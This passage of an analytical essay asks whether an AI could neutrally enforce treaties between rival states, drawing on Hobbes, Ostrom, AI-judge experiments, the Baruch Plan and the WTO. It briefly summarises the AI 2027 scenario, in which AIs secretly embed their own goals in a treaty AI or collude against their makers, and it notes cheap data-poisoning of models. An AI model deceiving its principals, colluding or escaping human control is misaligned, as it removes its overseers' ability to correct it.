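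Some recent statements fit the more hopeful account. Employees of AI companies published the letter *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026, and in September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) describes his three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Sam Altman, who runs its rival OpenAI, agreed about pacing and promised to match that commitment.

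One would expect a promise to match in an assurance game, but such a promise is also easy to make in a prisoner's dilemma. Allowing evaluators in is more informative, since they could discover whether a company was doing what it claimed, though they would have no power to stop a company that wasn't.

The voluntary accord that Trump signed with six technology companies on 29 September does not provide that power either. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). A company could break the accord and accept the embarrassment if it gained enough by doing so.

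Governments have mostly made progress on communication. In September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue. Such a channel could prevent a war that neither side wants. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche imagines AI agents accidentally breaking into one country's infrastructure while the other country struggles to show that it did not order an attack. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

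Trump and Xi went a little further when they met on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that, according to the American treasury secretary, they agreed to keep people involved in military decisions and not let AI take major military actions autonomously. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also mentions an agreement to establish minimum safety guardrails. But Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports that Trump, in a speech at the same summit, opposed any globalist regulation of AI, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes the dispute over American limits on chip exports as unresolved. The military principle, as the treasury secretary described it, leaves both countries free to keep developing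 more powerful AI. It also seems to rule out an AI enforcer that could use military force on its own authority.

### Building the enforcer before the halt

Enforcing a halt also poses a circular problem. Counting chips and measuring data centres' electricity use may not require a very advanced AI, but compelling a nuclear power to shut those data centres down might require one much stronger than any that exists. The obvious way to get that AI is to continue the race it is supposed to end.

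The parties could avoid this by having an AI of modest ability monitor the halt while states supplied the force. But states would then have to act together against a great power, which they have often failed to do. If the enforcer relied on its own abilities instead, whoever built it would have to win the race and then hand the enforcer over to serve everyone. In Fearon's terms, one gunslinger would be asking the other to put down his gun on the promise of a fair sheriff later. Rivals would have little reason to believe that promise, much as the Soviet Union distrusted the American offer in the Baruch Plan of 1946 to give up the atomic bomb once international controls were working.

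The halt would also need an exception. A cheater that kept improving its AI could eventually overtake an enforcer that stayed the same, so somebody would need permission to keep improving the enforcer after everyone else had agreed to stop such work.

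## Whether an AI could enforce accurately and neutrally

Suppose rival states somehow built an AI strong enough to punish any of them. It would deter cheating only if it usually punished the state that had cheated, and governments would submit to it only if they believed it did not favor a rival.

### How often the enforcer has to be right

The inspector in Ostrom's herder game can let an overgrazer off, or he can fine a herder who has done nothing wrong. In *Reflections on the commons*, Ostrom writes *y* for the probability that he fines an overgrazer and *x* for the probability that he mistakenly fines a herder who restrains. With a fine of size *F*, a herder does better to restrain only if

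(*y* − *x*) × *F* > 1,

where 1 is what he gains by overgrazing when there is no inspector.

In Ostrom's numerical example, the inspector is equally good at recognising honest herders and overgrazers. If he is right with probability *q*, then *y* is *q* and *x* is 1 − *q*, so the fine must exceed 1/(2*q* − 1).

| Verdicts that are right | Fine must exceed | Average loss to an honest herder from mistaken fines |
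|---|---|---|
| 55% | 10 | 4.50 |
| 70% | 2.50 | 0.75 |
| 75% | 2 | 0.50 |
| 95% | 1.11 | 0.06 |
| 99% | 1.02 | 0.01 |

Even an inspector who is right only 70 per cent of the time can deter overgrazing if the fine is above 2.5. A larger fine can therefore make up for poor accuracy, but honest herders then lose more to mistaken fines. At 55 per cent accuracy, these take nearly half of the 10 units that an honest herder earns. Below about 52 per cent, the herders would be better off with no inspector and a ruined meadow.

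An accurate AI could therefore enforce agreements with milder sanctions. If 95 per cent of its verdicts are right, a fine just above 1.11 is enough. Milder sanctions would be a large advantage among states, since withholding a payment is much less likely to start a war than blockading a port.

The parties could also choose which mistakes they would rather accept. A cautious enforcer that convicts only on strong evidence might fine 60 per cent of overgrazers and 1 per cent of honest herders, while a suspicious one might fine 95 per cent and 30 per cent. To deter overgrazing, the cautious enforcer needs a fine of about 1.7 and the suspicious one about 1.5, so they deter almost equally well. But mistaken fines cost an honest herder an average of about 0.02 a season under the cautious enforcer and 0.46 under the suspicious one.

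Even a very accurate enforcer's convictions may often be wrong if few parties cheat. Suppose 200 states have signed a treaty, 10 of them are cheating, and the enforcer judges each state once a year with 95 per cent accuracy. On average, it convicts 9.5 cheating states and 9.5 honest ones, so half of its convictions are wrong. At 99 per cent accuracy, about one in six is still wrong. If the threat of punishment deters all cheating, every conviction is a mistake. A convicted government could therefore always plausibly argue that it was innocent.

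An appeal helps only if the second judge makes different mistakes. If three inspectors are each right 70 per cent of the time and err independently, their majority verdict is right 78 per cent of the time, which is enough for a fine of 2 to work. Three copies of one AI would mostly make the same mistakes, so their majority verdict would be hardly more accurate than a single copy's. A state that found a blind spot in the AI could also use it to cheat repeatedly.

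Ostrom notes that a regulatory agency has to hire monitors and then make sure they do their jobs. An AI that read the satellite images itself would need fewer monitors, but somebody would still have to check the AI.

### Letting an AI run the commons

In an experiment published in 2022, Raphael Koster and others trained an AI to redistribute the proceeds of an investment game among human players. Its scheme penalised free riders, but a majority of players voted for it over the alternatives.

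Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024), in *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, studied a shared resource that players could run down. An allocator hands out resources from a common pool, and each player can return them with interest or keep the proceeds. The researchers first trained neural networks to imitate human players, so that they could study different rules in a simulated economy. They then designed the allocator by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to raise a score. It gave more when the pool was fuller, and it gave defectors less for a while before letting them back in. Human players ended up with a larger surplus under this allocator than under rules that gave unconditionally or simply rewarded cooperation with cooperation. The temporary penalty resembles the light first fines in the old irrigation systems.

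This is encouraging evidence that an AI can discover a workable penalty, but the game made enforcement easy. A computer recorded exactly what each player gave back, so the allocator had no disputed facts to settle. The allocator also controlled the supply of resources, whereas a state with its own coal mines does not depend on an enforcer for coal. Nobody could attack the allocator or seize the pool. The result is most relevant to an enforcer that holds something the parties want, such as their deposits or a fund that pays them to comply.

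*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) studies a similar problem on a network, where each participant also serves as a local resource pool for its neighbours. The AI planner sets how resources flow but does not directly control how participants use them. This network looks more like the uneven ties between countries, but the planner still works by allocating resources rather than by punishing parties that have resources of their own.

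Other experiments have used programs as the parties. In GovSim, a simulation from 2024, groups of language models shared resources such as a fishery, and most of the models tested exhausted them. GovSim had no enforcer, so it tests only how the parties behave. Long (2019) included an enforcer in *Escaping the State of Nature*, in which simple learning programs played a game modelled on Hobbes's state of nature. The programs cooperated once they could take account of one another's learning and vote for a sovereign that changed their rewards.

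Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked in *Artificial Leviathan* whether language models would create a sovereign by themselves. Nine agents running on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, each started with 2 units of food and 10 of land, and ate 1 unit of food a day. They could farm, trade, donate or rob. An agent facing a robber could fight back or concede and accept the robber's protection. In all four baseline runs, the agents fought at first and ended up under a single ruler.

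The rules of the simulation largely explain this. A concession was permanent and also bound everyone who had already submitted to the loser, and subordinates could not refuse when their superior robbed them, so the number of independent agents could fall but never rise. The ruler was also a successful robber who could keep taking food and land from the others, rather than a judge applying terms they had agreed on. *Artificial Leviathan* provides some evidence that language models will submit to a stronger party when they expect to lose, but almost none about whether a neutral enforcer would keep the peace.

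### AI models as judges

None of these games required anyone to interpret a vague rule, which a treaty's enforcer would often have to do. The closest evidence comes from tests of language models on ordinary legal disputes.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that earlier researchers had given to 31 American federal judges. Some versions made the defendant more sympathetic, and some had the lower court depart from precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. Law students had behaved the same way, while the professional judges had been swayed by sympathy. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make GPT-4o act more like the judges, but none worked.

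*The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary written by an AI model and lightly edited by humans, treats an AI judge's strict application of the law as a weakness. It suggests that experienced judges know when a strict reading would be unjust, and that there are probably not many cases in which strict application is best. Such cases may be more common with treaties, because a government that worries about favouritism has good reason to want a judge that ignores which country seems more deserving.

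In an April 2026 lecture, Posner described a second experiment, in which human judges and AI models had to decide which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the AI models were completely consistent and made no mistakes.

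Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, compared GPT-4o and two newer models with laypeople, lawyers and judges in six experiments comprising about 50,000 decisions. The models varied much less than the people did. But people weighed the rule against the justice of the case, and the models did not. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to do justice. Asking them to consider sympathy or to predict what a judge would do made them somewhat less rigid, which suggests that Posner and Saran's failure to do the same with GPT-4o may not be conclusive.

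Models have done worse on messier legal work. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports that when several models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, on average 72 per cent of their factual statements and less than 40 per cent of their legal reasoning were correct. If an enforcer's verdicts were right only 72 per cent of the time, a fine in the herder game would have to exceed 2.27, though an exam score is not a rate of correct verdicts. The most advanced models also produced rulings that could look professional to someone without legal training, which would make mistakes harder for the losing side to expose.

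### The same question in other words

Federal appeals judge Kevin Newsom asked AI models whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. He reasoned that models trained on so much everyday writing could help show how ordinary people use words. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested that idea on 138 invented insurance disputes. They put each one to 15 models in nine ways, for instance by changing "yes or no" to "no or yes", or asking whether the customer was *not* covered.

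Models gave the same verdict under all nine wordings in only 9 of 2,070 model-dispute pairs. Some wordings contained two negatives, which would confuse people too, but even without the four wordings that caused the most disagreement, the answers agreed in only a third of cases. GPT-4 was more consistent than most, giving the same verdict under at least eight wordings in about half of the disputes. It also made some odd judgements, such as strongly favouring payment to an artist who had filled her bathtub with paint, which leaked through the floor. Only 17 per cent of people thought that her cover for escaping water applied.

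Purushothama and colleagues tested older models, many of them small and with little training beyond predicting text, so newer ones may well do better. Their findings are also compatible with the consistency that Katz and Zamir found, because a model can answer a question the same way a thousand times and still change its answer when someone rewords it. In a treaty dispute, each government would try to have the AI asked in the wording that favored it, which Purushothama and colleagues call "prompt shopping". The parties could prevent much of it by agreeing on the wording of the questions when they sign, but they would then seek an advantage in the drafting.

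### A weapon the treaty does not mention

Suppose two states agree to keep no more than 100 long-range missiles each. Ten years later, one of them, already at the limit, builds 40 unmanned submarines that can each carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean. The treaty does not mention submarines, so an AI that keeps to the text would find no breach. If the AI instead considered what the limit was for, it might count each submarine as a missile and find that the state is 40 over.

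Either AI could be perfectly impartial in the sense that it would rule the same way if the other state had built the submarines. The parties could test this in advance with pairs of cases that differ only in which country did what. But the first reading helps whichever state is ahead in submarines, and the second helps the one behind. Testing for impartiality can't determine which reading is right, because the parties never agreed on one.

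If the enforcer behaved like the models that Katz and Zamir tested, its ruling would depend largely on its general instructions. It would allow the submarines if told to apply the terms, but it might ignore the terms altogether if told to do what is fair. The parties would therefore do best to choose an instruction before either knows who will invent the next weapon.

The parties to an arms treaty could allow every weapon it does not list, but then each new kind of weapon would weaken the limit. They could count any weapon of similar range and power, which would leave the AI to decide what is similar. Or the AI could refer unlisted weapons back to the parties, though a state that had such a weapon, such as a new type of submarine, would then have a reason to drag out the talks while it built more.

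Posner would leave close calls to people. According to the University of Chicago Law School, he said in his lecture that he wanted "a human to flip the coin" so that others could argue about the result. He also warned that the reasons an AI gives may not be what produced its decision. This would be a serious problem for a state that lost a case, because it could rebut every sentence of the ruling without addressing what actually caused the decision.

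### Whose judgement the machine applies

Coan and Surden (2025) warn of the "seeming neutrality and objectivity" of legal analysis by language models. They connect it to a hope, dating back at least to Jeremy Bentham, of removing human subjectivity from judging. But developers make many choices when they build a model, and these can greatly affect its rulings.

John Rizner and Matthew Krzus collected 158,388 pieces of advice from five AI systems on whether to break a contract for a more profitable offer when the other side would be fully compensated. Rizner reports in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* that, in the basic version, OpenAI's GPT-5 advised breaking the contract every time, Google's Gemini Pro 71.3 per cent of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9 per cent of the time. All five systems correctly calculated the price at which breaking the contract became profitable,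 so they apparently differed over whether paying compensation makes it acceptable to break a promise. Rizner works for a company that sells legal AI, but the gap is too large to dismiss easily.

The same split could matter to a treaty with mild fines. The models advised breach more often when a contract named a sum for breaking it, by an average of 8.9 percentage points. Rizner suggests that the models, like people in earlier experiments, took the sum as a sign that breach was permissible. An AI with that habit might advise its government to overfish and pay the fine, and an AI judge with the same habit might find that acceptable.

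The three models named here come from American companies. Models built in rival countries could differ at least as much over questions such as what counts as self-defence, and each government would probably find its own model's answers more natural. A company or government could also deliberately bias a model, by choosing its training data or by changing its instructions after the parties have approved it.

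People other than the builder may also be able to influence an AI enforcer. A speaker on a panel described in Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?* cited research by Google scientists on planting false information in the data that models learn from, which someone could do for as little as $60 by buying expired web domains and filling them with misleading material. The parties could train a treaty judge on material that both sides had vetted, but if it learned from the open internet, any intelligence service could try to manipulate it at little cost.

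Rizner recommends that parties to a contract who expect to rely on AI agree beforehand on a "model of record". States could do the same and keep a fixed copy of the model. The copy would have no information about new weapons, and rivals would have years to search it for weaknesses. If the states allowed updates, they would have to decide who makes them.

### An enforcer built by rivals

Rivals could try to make the enforcer neutral by building it together, but the AIs they use to design it might give it their own goals. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, the AI race continues, and American and Chinese AIs negotiate a treaty and design a new AI to uphold it. Both governments welcome the new AI as a guarantee of peace, but the older AIs have built their own goals into it, and it eventually kills off humanity. In the other ending, the American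 AI serves its makers, while the Chinese AI secretly makes a deal with it at China's expense.

In both endings, a government relies on an AI that is not really working for it, so the stories show that two governments can take part in a joint project without either controlling the result. Because they are fiction, they are not evidence of how a treaty AI would behave.

Suppose instead that American and Chinese engineers built the AI themselves and both governments had to approve every change. Neither government could then openly bias it in its own favour. They would have joint control if each could recognise a hidden advantage. But if one side's engineers were much better, the other side might approve a design it did not understand.

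Joint control would still not make the AI neutral. An AI built by two fishing powers could be fair between them but harsh to a small island state whose waters they both fish. The two powers could also agree to change the AI at the island's expense. If the AI consistently undercounted the catch of one power's boats, that power could veto the correction. In Ostrom's model, a herder can protect himself by refusing to sign a contract based on biased information, but he loses that protection once he signs.

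Ostrom also imagines several arbitrators offering their services to the herders, who pick the cheapest. States could likewise pick a panel of AIs from different builders and convict only on a majority vote. The disagreements Rizner found would help on questions of fact, since models from different builders may make different mistakes. On questions of value, though, the verdict could depend on who chose the panel. If GPT-5, Gemini Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 voted on Rizner's basic contract case, a majority would favour breaking the promise at least 71 per cent of the time. If a second model with Claude's views replaced Gemini, a majority would favour breaking it at most 8 per cent of the time.

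## How the enforcer would get its authority and its means of coercion

Rivals who trusted an AI's judgement would still have to put it in charge and give it something to threaten them with. Hobbes describes two ways a sovereign can arise. In a commonwealth *by institution*, people agree among themselves to submit to one man or assembly in return for protection. In a commonwealth *by acquisition*, someone wins power by force and the defeated submit in return for their lives. An AI enforcer would arise by institution if the rivals agreed to it in a treaty, and by acquisition if a state, a company or the AI itself imposed it on everyone else.

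Hobbes thought that a sovereign people choose because they fear one another has the same rights as a conqueror they surrender to because they fear him, since he held that a promise made out of fear still binds. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), however, a treaty is void if one side obtained it by an unlawful threat or use of force. If states accepted an AI enforcer under such a threat or use of force, their agreement would have no legal force.

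### Who enforces the agreement to create an enforcer?

An enforcer costs money and protects even states that did not help create it, so creating one is itself a collective action problem. If the parties need an enforcer to solve such problems, they cannot create one. If they can create one by themselves, they could perhaps have solved the original problem in the same way.

A defender can reply that the parties have to create the enforcer only once, whereas they would have to keep up their restraint for decades. In the ten-country climate example, each country gains 6.5 if all ten cut their emissions. Suppose an enforcer that could secure this costs 20 to build. No country would pay 20 for a gain of 6.5, but four countries could pledge 5 each, on condition that the project goes ahead only if all four pay. Any of the four that withheld its 5 would lose its 6.5, so they would keep their pledges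 even though the other six paid nothing. Once running, the enforcer could fine any party that did not pay its share of the upkeep.

A few rich countries can pay for the enforcer on everyone's behalf, but each country has to submit to it for itself. A country that stays out while the other nine cut still gets a payoff of 9.

The parties could instead agree that the enforcer gets its powers only when everyone has joined. As with climate treaties, that works only if the others would rather have no enforcer than go ahead without the last holdout. *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, 2006) found some evidence that people have this preference. In its experiments, groups often chose to set up an institution to punish free riders, which raised cooperation and left them better off, but players were unwilling to set one up if some of the group could free ride on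 it. A holdout in such a group has little to gain by waiting. The paper notes that standard theory does not account for this behaviour. Governments may be more willing than laboratory players to go ahead without a holdout when the stakes are high, and the other parties to the Kyoto Protocol did go ahead without the United States.

Bostrom doubts that a crisis would supply the political will, because the Cold War was a decades-long crisis that led to only limited disarmament. Both superpowers accepted that a nuclear war could start at any time, even by accident. Getting rid of most of the weapons would have reduced the danger and saved more than ten trillion dollars. A worse technology might frighten governments more, but it might also give them stronger reasons to cheat or stay out. Bostrom adds that by the time one reluctant country is ready to join, another may have changed its mind.

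### The Baruch Plan

Governments came closest to creating a nuclear Leviathan in 1946. On 14 June, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented his government's plan to a United Nations commission. His speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed an international authority that would own or manage every atomic activity dangerous to world security, and inspect and license the rest. Only this authority could do research on atomic explosives, because Baruch thought it had to lead the world in atomic knowledge to recognise misuse.

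Baruch considered punishment central to his plan. Under the United Nations Charter, the Security Council could punish a state only if all five great powers agreed, but he wanted "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He reasoned that a state that seized one of the authority's plants might build a bomb within twelve months, perhaps much sooner, leaving no time for long discussions. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), his automatic punishments went much further than Acheson and Lilienthal had recommended in their earlier report. Baruch left the nations to choose the penalties and did not say whose forces would carry them out. Time's *International Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic".

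The United States offered to stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones once the controls and punishments were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed before anyone signed a treaty. In March 1947 its representative, Andrei Gromyko, told the Security Council that a majority on the authority might make one-sided decisions. The Wanganui Chronicle's *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed* (1947) quotes him saying that his country could not hand over "the fate of its national economy" to such a body. He insisted that only the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, should punish violators.

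Gromyko had some reason to expect a hostile majority. When the commission voted on its report, ten members were in favour and only the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the plan then failed because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. Baruch would have needed Soviet consent to abolish the veto over punishments, and the Soviet Union wanted to keep it.

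The Soviet Union objected more to punishment than to monitoring. In November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection within the Security Council system, where his government could have blocked any penalty. A demonstrably neutral AI might have removed the complaint about the majority, but probably not the disagreement itself, because each side wanted the other to disarm first. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up on it, and that Stalin understood President Truman would not give up his bombs either. OSTI's *International Control* adds that the United States was afraid to part with its bombs because Soviet troops were in Europe and its own forces were shrinking.

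### What the enforcer could threaten

Baruch's silence about who would carry out the punishments matters because most sanctions depend on somebody else's obedience. The table compares the main candidates.

| Sanction | Who must obey | How the strongest state could resist |
|---|---|---|
| Forfeited deposit | Whoever holds the money | Deposit little, or refuse to replace what it has lost |
| Trade penalty | Customs officers in the other states | Threaten their exports in return |
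| Denial of computing power | Chip makers, data centre owners and their governments | Make its own chips and run its own data centres |
| Force, using states' troops | Other governments and their commanders | Threaten nuclear retaliation |
| Force, using machines the AI controls | Nobody, once the machines exist | Destroy or disable the machines |

Deposits need the least cooperation, since one bank or payment system can carry out the AI's verdict. But the deposit has to be worth more than the party can gain by cheating. In the earlier example of the disputed territory, that meant nearly a third of the territory's value. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and Russia went on fighting. Those reserves were not a deposit, but few treaties are likely to collect a larger sum. The government of the place where the deposit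 is held could also seize it.

Many governments would have to act together to impose a trade penalty, and each would prefer that the others risk a quarrel with a large customer. The European Union's threat against Florida's citrus growers did get the United States to change its policy, but the Union had a grievance of its own and a market big enough to hurt the growers. An AI enforcer would have to persuade states that had no grievance of their own.

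Control over computing power seems the natural means of coercion for an AI enforcer. If advanced chips stopped working unless the enforcer renewed their licences every month, it could punish a state that broke an agreement by withholding renewal, without asking anyone to act against a powerful neighbour. This might work well against countries that import their chips. But a country that designs and manufactures its own could leave out the licensing mechanism, so the sanction would be weakest against the states that most need restraining. It would also be poorly matched to violations such as overfishing. And the enforcer itself would run on chips in some country's territory, where the government might shut off its electricity before it could disable that country's chips.

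If the enforcer used military force, the parties would have to choose whether people or the AI controlled the weapons. Bostrom suggests that a global institution could keep its own nuclear weapons as a buffer against any state that tried to break out. If human crews controlled those weapons, the enforcer could act only when the crews obeyed, and some of them would come from the country being punished. If the AI controlled them, it would not depend on anyone's obedience. AI-controlled weapons are the only sanction in the table that would give the enforcer a sword in Hobbes's full sense, because all the others rely on power that the parties lend it and can withdraw.

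### The World Trade Organization's empty appeal body

The Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) shows how one powerful member can stop an international body from working. The Appellate Body has seven seats, and the WTO fills them by consensus, so any WTO member can block an appointment. The United States has done so for years, and the body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019. On 24 November 2026, Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time that the WTO start filling the vacancies. The United States again refused, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

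A state that loses a World Trade Organization (WTO) case can now appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no members. The ruling then never becomes final, so the winner cannot get the WTO's permission to retaliate. Lester writes in *Ending the WTO Dispute Settlement Crisis* that this has happened to most panel reports. After a panel found in 2020 that American tariffs on Chinese goods broke the rules, the United States appealed and kept the tariffs, according to the Korean journalist 도 in *이러려고 7년을 막았나*. Kanth (2026) reports in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* that in February 2026 the United States blocked appointments to the body for the 95th time while appealing to it against a ruling on US tax credits.

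The rest of the system still works. The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026) reports that the WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, told reporters it is a "myth" that the system no longer functions. By March 2026, members had brought 22 new disputes in two years and settled eight others among themselves. A group of 61 members, which includes China and the European Union but not the United States, had promised to take appeals to arbitrators instead. EIN Presswire's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal* reports that two appeals have been resolved this way. States can evidently arrange to have their disputes judged, but they cannot make the strongest state take part.

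An AI would leave no vacancies, but it would need electricity, repairs, updates and money. If the parties had to renew any of these unanimously, one of them could stop the enforcer from working by refusing. Under the WTO's "negative consensus" rule, which USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026) mentions, members adopt an unappealed panel report unless they all agree to reject it. The parties could fund an enforcer the same way, so that its budget continued unless they all agreed to end it.

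A safeguard that prevents one state from obstructing the enforcer would also make it harder for the parties to withdraw the enforcer's authority if it went wrong. The United States says that the WTO's appeal body created rights and obligations that members had never agreed to, and claims to have identified 56 examples between 2000 and 2019. Many members reject the US response of blocking appointments to the body, and the complaint may be partly a cover for protecting American industries. But under the safeguard, a state that sincerely believed an AI enforcer was inventing terms could not stop it alone.

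### Imposing the enforcer

Imposing an enforcer avoids the regress because only one party has to act. Bostrom's argument allows for a dominant superpower, which could impose one in a sufficiently dire emergency, and he says the capacity he calls for need not work by "fully legitimate means". He is describing what would stop the devastation, but does not claim that the superpower would have a right to impose an enforcer.

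His own list of drawbacks includes legitimacy. Even an ordinary global institution is further from individuals and peoples than a national government is, so some people may see it as less legitimate. A superpower's enforcer would start with much less goodwill, because the superpower would be judging its own case and other states would be subject to terms they had not negotiated. Those states would also have less reason to cooperate willingly, so the enforcer would have to rely more on surveillance and force than an enforcer they had chosen would. If rivals saw it coming, they might attack before it was finished.

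The best case for imposing an enforcer without consent is an emergency. If a government were about to release a disease that could kill billions of people, few people would insist that its neighbours get its permission before stopping it. This justifies stopping the release, but it does not obviously justify ruling the country afterwards.

### Knowing better and being in charge

A defender might say that the AI deserves to be in charge, however it gained power, because it would make better decisions than governments do. The most promising basis for this claim is the philosopher Joseph Raz's "service conception" of authority, from *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). On this view, authorities exist to help people do what they already have good reason to do. An authority is normally legitimate if its subjects would act on those reasons better by following its directives than by relying on their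 own judgement.

Two states that fish the same stock both have reason to keep it alive. If their ministers overestimate the stock every year because the fleets lobby them, and the AI does not, both states would do better to accept the AI's estimate. The AI could help even if the ministers were equally well informed. One government may honestly think the right quota is 48,000 tonnes and the other 52,000, and they could argue until the fish were gone. Both would be better off following a single ruling of 50,000.

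Under Raz's test, the AI's competence could justify authority only over particular matters and particular states. The AI might pass the test for fish stocks but not for borders, or for a country with no fisheries scientists but not for one with excellent scientists. The test therefore suits a limited mandate. Raz also held that on some matters it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide correctly, and a nation's form of government is a plausible example. A ruling can also coordinate the fleets only if they follow it, so even a very capable AI could not provide that service to states that ignored it.

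In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund argues that knowing better does not entitle someone to be in charge, and he calls the assumption that it does the "expert/boss fallacy". A doctor who knows what her neighbour should eat still has no right to lock his fridge. Estlund grants that some people may know better than others how to govern, but he argues that political authority needs a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept, and reasonable people will disagree about who the experts are. Governments might all accept that an AI counts fishing boats more accurately than they do, but they have much less reason to accept that it knows how a rich country and a poor one should divide the catch, especially when models from different companies disagree about whether it is acceptable to break a contract.

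Raz's side can answer that the neighbour's diet harms only himself, whereas a state that overfishes or builds a dangerous weapon harms others, so it has a weaker claim to make its own mistakes. Estlund's theory leaves some room for this answer, because he thinks people can come under an authority without consenting if it would be wrong of them to refuse. In his example, a flight attendant takes charge after a plane crash and tells an unhurt passenger to help the injured. The passenger has a duty to obey even if he never agreed to it.

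A Hobbesian could compare a government to the passenger and argue that it would be wrong to refuse an enforcer that could prevent a catastrophe. The comparison works best if nobody else can take charge, as after the crash, when there is one flight attendant and no time to discuss alternatives. But governments could propose a different AI, a human agency, or a monitor with no power to punish, and a state that preferred one of those would not clearly be wrong to refuse the enforcer.

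## Whether the enforcer's power could be kept limited

Governments would be more likely to accept an AI enforcer if its authority extended no further than the treaty they had signed. Hobbes thought nobody could limit a sovereign in this way, so anyone who uses his argument to support a limited enforcer has to explain where he went wrong.

### Hobbes's regress

In *Leviathan. The Second Part*, Hobbes argues that subjects make their covenant with one another and not with the sovereign, who promises nothing and so cannot break it. If the sovereign had promised to respect certain limits, some subjects might accuse him of breaking his word while he or other subjects denied it. Since "there is in this case no judge to decide the controversy", they would have to fight it out, which is what they had wanted a sovereign to prevent. Hobbes adds in chapter 29 that setting the laws above the sovereign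 also sets a judge above him with the power to punish him. That judge would then be the real sovereign and, by the same reasoning, would need another judge above him, and so on without end.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy* distinguishes three answers to the question of who judges whether an enforcer has exceeded its powers. Suppose a treaty gives an AI authority over carbon emissions, and a member complains that the AI has exceeded it. If each member decides for itself whether the complaint is right, any member facing a penalty can escape it by complaining. If a court with limited powers decides, someone must judge whether the court has exceeded its own powers. If the court's rulings are final whatever it decides, the court has the unlimited power of Hobbes's Leviathan.

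*Hobbesian Sovereignty and the Rights of Subjects* (Curran 2019) distinguishes Hobbes's practical argument, that divided power leads to civil war, from his logical one, that a supreme authority cannot have anyone above it. The logical argument proves little about an AI enforcer, because the enforcer need not be supreme. Hobbes says that the kings of Sparta, who led its armies but answered to magistrates called ephors, were ministers of those who could limit them, not sovereigns. An AI that only enforced a carbon agreement could be a minister too. But the sovereign would then be the group of states that set its limits, and the original problem was that no power stood over those states. Hobbes's practical worry that they would quarrel over the limits therefore remains. Lecture notes from Pomona College call some of his other arguments for unlimited power "lousy", but rank as his best the argument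 that there would be no common judge to settle such disputes.

The philosopher Jean Hampton reconstructed this reasoning in *Hobbes and the Social Contract Tradition* (1986). As Walsh (2022) summarises her account, subjects under a limited ruler each interpret the rules as they see fit, never settle their conflicts peacefully, and eventually destroy the commonwealth. Hampton thinks the argument fails on Hobbes's own terms. Hobbes needs subjects to give up their power to the sovereign permanently, but he also lets them resist anyone who threatens their lives, including the sovereign. He says, too, that they owe obedience only while the sovereign protects them, so they must keep judging whether the sovereign is doing so. According to Hampton, people who keep making that judgment can only lend a ruler their power, as they might to an agent they can dismiss. In a passage that Curran quotes, she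 writes that a whole chapter of *Leviathan* explains when subjects may "renege on their contract creating the sovereign".

If Hampton is right, even Hobbes's sovereign depends on his subjects' continuing judgement, so an unlimited enforcer would already have this weakness, and limiting its power would not introduce it. A nuclear power can also defend itself much better than a single subject can, and it would certainly decide for itself whether the enforcer threatened its survival. Whatever the treaty's terms, states would therefore only be lending the enforcer its power, unless the enforcer became too strong for them to take that power back.

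### Polecats and lions

John Locke answered the case for absolute rule in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He mocks the idea that people would guard against polecats and foxes but "think it safety, to be devoured by lions". He held that two people are in the state of nature when neither can appeal to a judge if the other harms him. A subject with no appeal against his ruler is therefore still in the state of nature with that ruler, who now has everybody else's strength behind him. A small fishing country might likewise exchange the risk of a quarrel with its neighbour's navy for the risk of one with an enforcer that no navy could resist.

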